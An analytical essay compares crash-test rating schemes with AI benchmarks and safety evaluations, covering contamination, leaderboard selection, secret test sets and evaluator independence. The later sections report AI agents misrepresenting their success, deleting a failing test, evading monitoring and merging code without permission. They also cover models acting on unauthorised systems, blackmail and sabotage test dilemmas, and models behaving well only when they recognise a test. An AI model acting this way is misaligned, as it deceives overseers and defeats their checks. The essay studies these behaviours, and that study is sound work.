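Crash tests are too expensive to repeat across a grid of test conditions. Since 2013, Euro NCAP has used carmakers' predictions for the impact of a pedestrian's head on the front of a car. In 2026 it extended this use of predictions to full-scale crashes. A carmaker can predict each dummy reading, and the prediction counts if the measured value differs from it by no more than 25% of the width of a colour band. Otherwise the measured value counts.

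Suppose a band covers 4 mm of chest compression, so the tolerance is 1 mm. If a maker predicts 21 mm and the test gives 22 mm, the car gets the score for 21 mm. If the test gives 23 mm, it gets the score for 23 mm. Ellway and colleagues say that Euro NCAP wanted to avoid arguments over random differences between tests. A result slightly worse than predicted doesn't lower the score, and a slightly better one doesn't raise it. But a maker that knows its car well can gain by predicting slightly better results than it expects, much as an optimistic simulation can help in the IIHS whiplash test.

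Simulation lets Euro NCAP vary the people in the car without wrecking more cars. One simulation of the 35 km/h frontal crash, for example, swaps the small woman at the wheel with the average-sized man beside her. There are three such simulations, and the carmaker runs two sled tests to check them. The simulations count only if their results match the sled tests closely enough. Together, the sled tests and simulations are worth 10 of the 40 points for frontal impact.

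A belt tuned to one dummy in one seat is less likely to do well in all of these combinations. But the maker still knows every combination and supplies the computer model of its car, so the comparison with physical tests is essential.

From 2020 to 2025, Euro NCAP used two fixed sled tests to score protection for the person sitting on the far side from a side impact. Carmakers now submit a catalogue of simulations, and Euro NCAP randomly chooses which ones to compare with physical tests. The score then depends on how far the dummy's head moves in the simulations. Scoring the physical tests would have been unfair, since different cars would have faced different tests. Carmakers must submit all their results before they learn which simulations will be checked, so they can't concentrate on making their simulation models accurate for two known crashes.

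Euro NCAP has not yet introduced this kind of randomness into its full-scale side crash tests. For 2029 it is considering a random choice of which side to hit, which would discourage carmakers from strengthening only one side, as several did with their small SUVs.

### Designs that suit the dummy

Varying the crash does not help when the measuring instrument is at fault. For example, carmakers have learned to lift the side-impact dummy's arm so that it can't push in the top rib. This improves the score, but it protects a person only if a human arm would do the same damage, and tests with the dummy can't show whether it would.

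An international group of experts discussed the problem in 2024 but did not agree on the cause. The arm may be too stiff, the dummy's ribs are wider than human ribs at that height, and the shoulder's design may contribute. The group has no plans to change the dummy, partly because it lacks data on how human bodies respond and partly because changing one component could disrupt how the others work.

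Euro NCAP's alternative assessment of the top rib is a narrow exception. The carmaker must report the problem before the official test and show that only the arm is pressing on the rib, not the door, seat or another part of the car. It must also simulate the dummy with and without this contact and supply results from a human body model. Even then, the exception changes only the limits for a very bad reading from that rib. Normal scoring still applies to the other ribs, and the carmaker can't use the exception if the side airbag deploys incorrectly.

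The exception gives carmakers less reason to spend effort on lifting an arm that they could spend on protecting people. It also depends on a human model that the carmaker runs itself, so Euro NCAP is partly replacing one imperfect instrument with another. But the dummy and the model are unlikely to have exactly the same faults, and a design that exploits a quirk of the dummy will often look worse in the model.

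Track tests have a similar weakness. The cars, cyclists and motorcyclists in them are foam targets with metal inside, which makes them look real to cameras and radar. Perez and colleagues did not test changes in the type or appearance of a target, because they couldn't be sure that sensors trained on real road users would still recognise an altered target, so a failure might be due to the target rather than the system. But a system that passed every test with the usual targets could have learned to recognise them better than it recognises people.

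## AI benchmarks that are refreshed, varied or kept secret

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to compare models, much as car buyers use crash ratings. Carmakers had to add steel to suit the small overlap barrier, but a language model can come to fit its test without anyone intending it. The model learns from huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and if that text includes the test questions and answers, it can learn those too.

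### How a model comes to fit a benchmark

Researchers call this contamination. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that became a standard measure of coding ability after its release in 2024. The tasks come from real repairs to 12 open-source projects, so anyone can read the original programmers' solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized of each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's model reproduced details of the description and the line numbers of the repair from a task's ID alone.

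Evidence that a model remembers some tasks doesn't show how much contamination raised its score. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting with a specific name that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. If memory explains all 31, it added at least six percentage points to the model's score, at a time when the best scores were around 80%.

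A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmark's without copying any of its questions. This is harder to judge, because practice on programming tasks may well make a model a better programmer. It counts as design tuning only if the model improves much less on similar tasks in an unfamiliar form than on the benchmark. Searching the training data for copied questions won't show whether this has happened, so evaluators need to test the model on new tasks.

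Developers can also raise a score by choosing what to report. In Chatbot Arena, anyone can submit a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score, and if model A is *d* points ahead of model B, the expected share of votes for A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that Arena's operators let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and a lead of that size means winning about 64% of the time. They also entered several private versions in the real Arena and found that choosing the best score gave an advantage even when the models were identical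 or nearly so.

Luck can explain only part of a 100-point gain. A score based on 3,000 votes has a chance error of roughly six points, and the best of ten identical models would on average come out about ten points ahead. The rest would have to come from versions that voters prefer. A company may reasonably release its most popular version, but voters' preferences are an imperfect measure of ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs on long tasks with real consequences. It also quotes Singh and colleagues' finding that the Arena showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones. The makers of the closed models therefore got more data on what voters like.

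The harness, the software that passes a task to the model and carries out its actions, can affect a score as much as the choice of version. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. With OpenAI's own harness it scored 99.9%. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that it changed two settings to match real use better and did not aim them at this benchmark. That may be true, but a buyer who compared the 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard harness would be badly misled.

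### Refreshed questions

One remedy for contamination is to use questions that are newer than the model. *LiveBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark built partly from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and datasets. Every question has an answer that a program can check, so the score doesn't depend on a human or AI judge. The maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), so the whole set turns over in about six months.

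If the oldest questions go first, and a developer stopped collecting training data *n* months before the test, the share of questions that are too new to be in the data is

n/6, up to a maximum of 1

With a gap of four months, the model can't have seen two-thirds of the questions. But LiveBench has also released its questions, so each batch can end up in later models' training data, and the maintainers have to keep replacing them. Refreshing prevents memorisation better than it prevents practice, because a developer can still train on last year's competition problems to prepare for this year's. However, a model that then solves new problems has learned something useful.

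OpenAI used newer test items to check one of its own results. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but older flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, all from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when allowed more steps.

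These drops resemble the difference between the two sides of the Toyota RAV4, but are much weaker evidence of fitting to the test. The right side of a car is nearly a mirror image of the left, whereas nobody has shown that the newer flaws are as easy to exploit as the older ones, and OpenAI notes that some may not permit a full attack. The comparison between the two models is more informative. On recent flaws, Astra did more than three times as well as its predecessor, so a good part of its progress must be real.

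New questions can also contain new mistakes. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

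If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can get at most 70% from the sound ones, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some had tests so lax that incomplete solutions could pass, but the engineers who reviewed them judged this the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Models probably also passed some tasks whose tests required unstated details, by guessing well or remembering the original solution. OpenAI says that replacing the old benchmark had reduced contamination, but the new scores were still unreliable.

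### Varied questions

Several versions of the same question can show whether a model answers it reliably. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, did this with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five current models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They then added three variations of each question, which change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

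Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and the variations. For the least consistent model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with visual errors than with text.

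A fall from 97% to 86% sounds like a hidden weakness, but simple arithmetic can produce most of it. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are random, its chance of getting four in a row right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

So the result doesn't show that models had learned one wording of a question better than another. Showing that would require comparing scores on the original questions with scores on the variations. Even that comparison would be slightly unfair, because Kelly and colleagues chose originals that a model had already got wrong. For the same reason, the error rates don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

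The stricter scoring helps separate models that look almost identical on a single try. The top five were two points apart on the ordinary measure but about 12 points apart on the stricter one, from 80.5% to 92.4%. IIHS had a similar problem with the Dodge Dart, whose door stayed shut in one crash test and opened in the next. IIHS can't afford to crash every car many times, but asking a model the same question again costs very little.

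Only about a fifth of the questions are public, so developers can't prepare for each of the others individually, as carmakers can for the poles and bollards in Euro NCAP's robustness layers. But Kelly and colleagues work for Google, whose models are among those tested, and outsiders can't inspect most of the exam. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest, which is mildly reassuring.

### Secret questions

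Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, kept nearly all the questions in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath secret. It published the first problems in November 2024, when older tests of school and competition mathematics no longer separated the best models. In 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 much harder problems, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a problem whose answer a computer could check. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

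OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had some of its unpublished problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know about the funding. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced a new model, o3. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. An Epoch AI reply in the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

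A verbal agreement is hard to check, but the 20 held-out problems made a test possible. If OpenAI's models had learned from the problems the company held, they should have scored higher on those than on the held-out ones. The table combines the GPT-5.4 results with earlier ones from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Solved among the 28 problems OpenAI had | Solved among the 20 held-out problems |
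|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 result. But the held-out problems may have been easier, which could hide a small advantage from OpenAI's access to the others. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but not all the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI found neither this gap nor the one on Tier 4 statistically significant.

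Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Tier 4 ranking in June 2026 with a score of 88%. Anthropic had no privileged access to the problems, so contamination through such access can't explain that score. OpenAI's scores rose over the same period, probably for at least some of the same reasons.

Another drawback of secrecy was that few people could look for mistakes. OpenAI's access to the benchmark had created a conflict of interest, but it also helped to expose the faults, because OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had AI models screen the problems and mathematicians review them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision of June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43, two of them public.

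GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. It also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The rise from 5% took 14 months, while the moderate overlap test took about 18 years to saturate.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, which exaggerates the rise somewhat. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only about 62% on the original 50 problems. Still, the best score on the old version had risen from 5% to 38% before the correction, so the errors explain only part of the increase.

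### Telling tuning from progress

Models may saturate a test because they have gained the ability it was supposed to measure, just as cars earned good moderate overlap grades because their passenger compartments had become stronger. The held-out results make that likely for Tier 4, but a correct final answer doesn't prove that a model did the mathematics the problem's author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, a mathematician who contributed problems, found that earlier models had solved two of them with unintended numerical shortcuts. Astra's solution to the last unsolved problem, also by Pantone, was close to Pantone's own.

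Tests that require whole proofs leave less room for such shortcuts. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems ten new research problems in each batch. In October 2026 each system had 24 hours without human help, and 30 experts then graded the anonymised proofs. Wrong answers lost points, which discouraged guessing. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, solved nine. Both scores were two higher than in the previous batch. Ten problems are a small sample, and batches may differ in difficulty, but tuning to Tier 4 seems unlikely to have produced proofs that passed this review. The method takes more human time than automatic scoring, since the experts had to meet for two days to grade five systems.

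Epoch AI has also moved to problems that nobody had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Of the first five models tested, Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none. Astra had nearly completed Tier 4 within the same few weeks. Its Tier 4 result showed real ability up to a certain difficulty but could not measure ability beyond it.

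An open problem has no known answer that could leak before the test begins. Once someone publishes a proof, later models can learn it, so the set becomes less useful with each problem solved. Adamczewski and Bloom also wanted to correct a bias in the news about AI and mathematics. Announcements of solved problems don't measure ability systematically, because they don't come from giving every model the same problems. Their benchmark gives each model all 68 problems, with a budget of $300 for each.

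### Comparing scores from different tests

Every change to a benchmark's questions makes old and new scores harder to compare. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. A reader comparing one model's score from May with another's from July could have mistaken the correction for progress. Crash ratings have the same problem, as when the Fiat Punto fell from five stars to zero under new rules.

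The most direct solution is to run old models on the new questions. This is much easier with software than with cars, since nobody has to find and wreck a 2005 Punto. But it costs computing time, and a developer may have withdrawn the old model. Statistical linking offers another way. It uses models that have taken both tests to place the tests on a common scale, much as examiners compare different years' exam papers. In a common form of the method, a model with ability *C* gets an expected score of

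1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test with difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones.

Suppose model A scores 80% on an old test, model B scores 90% on the old test and 40% on a new one, and model C scores 70% on the new one. If *a* is 1 for both tests, B is 0.81 units ahead of A, and C is 1.25 ahead of B. C is therefore 2.06 units ahead of A, although the two never took the same test, and has an expected score of about 97% on the old one. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied linking to a large collection of published results. The estimated ability of new models rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the method did not use release dates.

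Linking can't remove contamination from the scores it uses. If B had memorised part of the old test and would otherwise have scored 80%, the same as A, then C's lead over A should be 1.25 rather than 2.06. B's memorisation would therefore distort the comparison between A and C even if neither of them had memorised any answers. The method also needs enough models that score near the middle of both scales. Once a test is saturated, a difference between 98% and 99% may be only luck, but the formula converts it into a sizeable difference in ability.

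A single scale also hides differences between kinds of work, so the model with the highest overall score may not be the highest scorer in programming. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But on the software engineering index in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 points to 164.

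## Whether changing tests would work for AI safety evaluations

Developers want high scores on FrontierMath and most other AI benchmarks, but safety evaluations look for things developers would rather not find. Some test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others test for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving the people who oversee the model.

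A car that does well in the small overlap test has withstood a real crash, but a model that fails to break into a network may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. A developer can get a reassuring result by testing half-heartedly, without tuning the model to the test. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI therefore requires "at least state-of-the-art" ways of drawing out a model's abilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Examples include more computing time, software tools and further training.

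Saturation is also harder to interpret. When models pass nearly every task in a test of dangerous abilities, evaluators can no longer use it to rule out danger or to tell how great the danger is. A test of harmful behaviour saturates when nearly every model behaves well in it. This may mean that the models are safe, or that the test no longer detects harmful behaviour.

### Who tests, and what they can publish

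IIHS and Euro NCAP can publish a bad result for a car without asking its maker. AI evaluators don't yet have that freedom. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

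These removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers know this evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it, whereas anyone who doubts an IIHS grade can look at the measurements.

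Some assessments have lost less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A company can also allow criticism that it has the power to stop. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The three METR researchers had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing, although they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that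 the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards and training.

That review suggests Anthropic will accept unwelcome findings, at least when the overall verdict is mild. It doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a major product was too dangerous to sell. IIHS doesn't depend on carmakers for money or cars.

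### The product as sold

Evaluators can buy access to a released model as easily as IIHS buys a car. But they usually have to send their questions to the developer's computers, so a question is no longer entirely secret once they have used it. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or study the questions, but outsiders can't easily check whether the developer complies. If a model's weights are downloadable, evaluators can avoid this problem by running the model on their own machines.

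For some risks, the product as sold is also the wrong thing to test. Cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards that come with released models, as Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This makes sense because a skilled attacker may get round the safeguards or steal the model, but ordinary customers use the model with its safeguards on. Evaluators should report both results separately, much as Euro NCAP scores crash protection separately from crash avoidance. They also need access to unreleased models, because a developer may use these for its own work long before release.

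Testing without safeguards can do damage. In four of these evaluations, all from the same outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents, which it later found while gathering records for METR. A much wider search found no other cases as serious.

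Outside scrutiny helped in this case, but the incidents also show a risk of changing tests, because every new test needs a new set-up that someone can get wrong. A badly isolated AI test can harm people uninvolved in it, which is worse than the wasted car that may result from a badly planned crash test.

### A product that keeps changing

A car's structure stays the same after it leaves the factory, but an AI developer can change a model's training, instructions or safeguards at any time. Other companies also build the model into their own products, with different tools and often under a different name.

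Even the AI's name can affect a test result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than the model's ideas about AI in general. The same model sold under another name may therefore behave worse than the tested version.

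An AI rating should specify the version of the model, its instructions and its tools, and should expire much sooner than the six to nine years Euro NCAP allows. Evaluators could also vary the name and the tools at random, as Euro NCAP varies the conditions of its braking tests. This would show whether a good result depends on one set-up.

### Checking the tests against real events

Crash records and insurance claims helped IIHS decide what to measure. Similar records exist for some everyday misbehaviour by AI. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions of people programming with AI agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a software test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Others merged their changes into a project's main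 code without permission.

Evaluators could use such records to check whether models that behave well in tests also behave well in real use. If one model seriously misrepresents its success in 2% of sessions and another in 1%, about 2,300 sessions with each would usually be enough to detect the difference. A popular programming agent produces that many very quickly, whereas researchers waited eight years for enough crashes to estimate the small overlap test's effect. However, the two models' sessions would have to involve similar users and tasks, and Zhang's sessions came from a public collection and from traffic at Transluce, Zhang's own organisation.

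Catastrophes are a different matter. California's law on advanced AI, published as the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A clean record says little about such rare events. Suppose 20 comparable models had each been in use for a year without a catastrophe. The 95% upper limit for the yearly risk from one model would be

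1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

which would be far too high to accept. The next model would also be more capable than those 20, so their record would say even less about it. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that limited abilities account for most of the present safety, that reassurance will fade as models improve.

Reports of near misses can fill part of the gap. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exclusion is sensible because a developer that had to report every bad test result as an incident would have a reason to run easier tests.

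### Three years and fourteen months

Euro NCAP changes its tests every three years, but the hardest tier of FrontierMath reached saturation in 14 months. If a test remains useful for *T* months and evaluators replace it every *U* months, it is useful for a share of the time equal to

T / U, up to a maximum of 1

If *T* is 14 months and *U* is 36, evaluators would have a useful test for 39% of each cycle and none for the remaining 22 months. A two-year cycle would shorten that gap to ten months.

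A mathematics benchmark is only a rough guide to how long a safety test would last, and the pace of progress varies. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A test that would have lasted 14 months at the old pace would last seven at the new one. Halving the FrontierMath figure would be wrong, though, because most of its 14 months came after October 2025.

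AI developers can retrain a model much faster than carmakers can redesign a car body, so they need less notice of a new test. How often the tests can change probably depends more on how fast evaluators can write them and fix their mistakes. Some methods are slow by nature, such as human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. By the time such a study is finished, the developer may have replaced the model.

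### Training on cases like the test

Even frequent changes won't help much if the new questions are too similar to the old ones. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal only by doing something wrong. In the best-known one, the AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers used Claude to write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good conduct in them. Sonnet 4's original training came before the blackmail test was published, so the model couldn't have memorised the test.

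The misbehavior rate is how often the model misbehaved on average across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amount of training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does nothing wrong | 30 million tokens | 15% |
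| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two methods do equally well on this measure, but the model trained on advice did best in a broader automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the researchers warn that it is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

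Anthropic had used this kind of training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had changed its methods. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence than this comparison.

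The result resembles the Toyota RAV4's strong left side and weak right side, but it is more troubling for anyone who hopes that varying tests will prevent tuning. Euro NCAP hopes its published variations will lead carmakers to build systems that work in general. Here the developer easily produced thousands of variations and trained on them, and the model still didn't improve in general. The model would probably also have passed new blackmail dilemmas drawn at random, so evaluators needed a different kind of test to find the weakness.

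The study is limited because Anthropic ran it on its own models, mostly smaller ones, and used an older version of the audit. The audit also covers only some failures, so it might have missed weaknesses in a model trained on advice. Still, the comparison shows that a good held-out test can help a developer choose a training method. Without the audit, Anthropic would have had little reason to prefer the method that worked more widely.

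### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may be able to detect that a situation is artificial. In a review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this ability, known as evaluation awareness, may weaken the evidence from tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

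Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion *m* of real situations. It recognises a proportion *q* of tests and always behaves well in those. The tests will then show misbehaviour at a rate of

m(1 − q)

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time, except in tests it recognises, where it behaves well. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 1%. If a later model misbehaves just as often but recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. An unchanged test would then show a fivefold improvement even though the model's underlying behaviour hadn't improved. A test can also overstate misbehaviour, if a model treats an obviously fictional situation as a game and behaves worse than it would in real use.

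Replacing the questions prevents a model from answering from memory, but it doesn't make the test look more like real life. Evaluators can base new tests on real tasks and check the results against records such as Zhang's. Neither method is enough to assess rare and catastrophic behaviour, which hardly ever appears in records of ordinary use.

### What the rules fix

Current laws don't tie AI developers to particular tests. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers can comply with the underlying law in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's powers to enforce that law, including by recalling a model, start in August 2026. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists benchmarks, human uplift studies and red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, among the evaluations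 expected under the code. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* often requires developers to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Developers carry out a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and run lighter evaluations at points they define themselves, such as after a certain time or amount of training. They needn't repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", which saves effort but also gives them some room to keep relying on an old test.

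SB 53 leaves still more to the developer. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including its own thresholds for when a model's abilities are dangerous. It must review the plan at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, but it decides what counts as substantial. The law refers to national and international standards and industry best practices but doesn't name a test.

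New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits will add more if the auditors can question a developer's choice of tests than if they can only check that it ran them.

This flexibility prevents lock-in to an outdated test, but it makes results from different developers hard to compare and lets the company under assessment move the pass mark. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists revised thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with new biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds may well be better, but outsiders could judge that more easily if someone else had set them. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models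 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

The laws do lock in one measure, the computing power used in training, which determines whose models need assessing. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter expected its duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. When the code came out in 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the EU threshold within a few years. These thresholds can become outdated just as crash tests can, and they are harder to change because they are written into law.

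### Regular revision or stable tests

The same experts recommended reviewing the code on a regular schedule, for example every two years, to make changes more predictable for developers, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Two years is reasonable for a document that sets out duties in general terms, but judging by FrontierMath, it would be too long for the tests themselves.

There are also good arguments for keeping tests the same. When Anthropic opened its offices to METR, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face argued that both access and repeatable tests matter. Others can't check a result unless they can repeat the test. Developers that face penalties also need to know what the law expects of them, and governments need measurements they can compare over time to tell how fast a danger is growing.

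To some extent, METR already combines a measure it can compare across models with tests it keeps secret. For its review of Claude Opus 4.6, it had "time horizon" estimates for four successive Opus models, which show a trend. A model's time horizon is the length of the programming tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR also had early results from several unreleased evaluations, which are harder for a developer to prepare for.

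A fuller version of this design would keep the same aims for years. SB 53 already describes suitable ones: whether a model could give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Evaluators would publish these aims and the date of each revision, but not the new questions. If they replaced half the questions every six months, the whole set would change in a year, which is shorter than the useful life of the FrontierMath tier. They would also need a published rule for replacing a test early, or a developer with a bad result could complain that they had changed the test to make it fail.

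Some questions would stay the same, partly to show trends and partly to reveal tuning. To separate tuning from progress, evaluators would give an older model and a newer one both the unchanged questions and a fresh set, and calculate

excess gain = (U₂ − U₁) − (F₂ − F₁)

where *U* is the score on the unchanged questions, *F* the score on the fresh ones, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the older and the newer model. Suppose the older model scores 40% on both sets, while the newer one scores 70% on the unchanged questions and 55% on the fresh ones. The excess gain is 15 points, which suggests that the newer model has learned something about the old questions in particular.

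Evaluators would need about 170 questions in each set to distinguish a 15-point difference from chance, or somewhat fewer if both models tend to fail on the same ones. The unchanged questions would have to stay secret through repeated tests, which is harder with so many. Developers would also have to keep older models available to evaluators after withdrawing them from sale.

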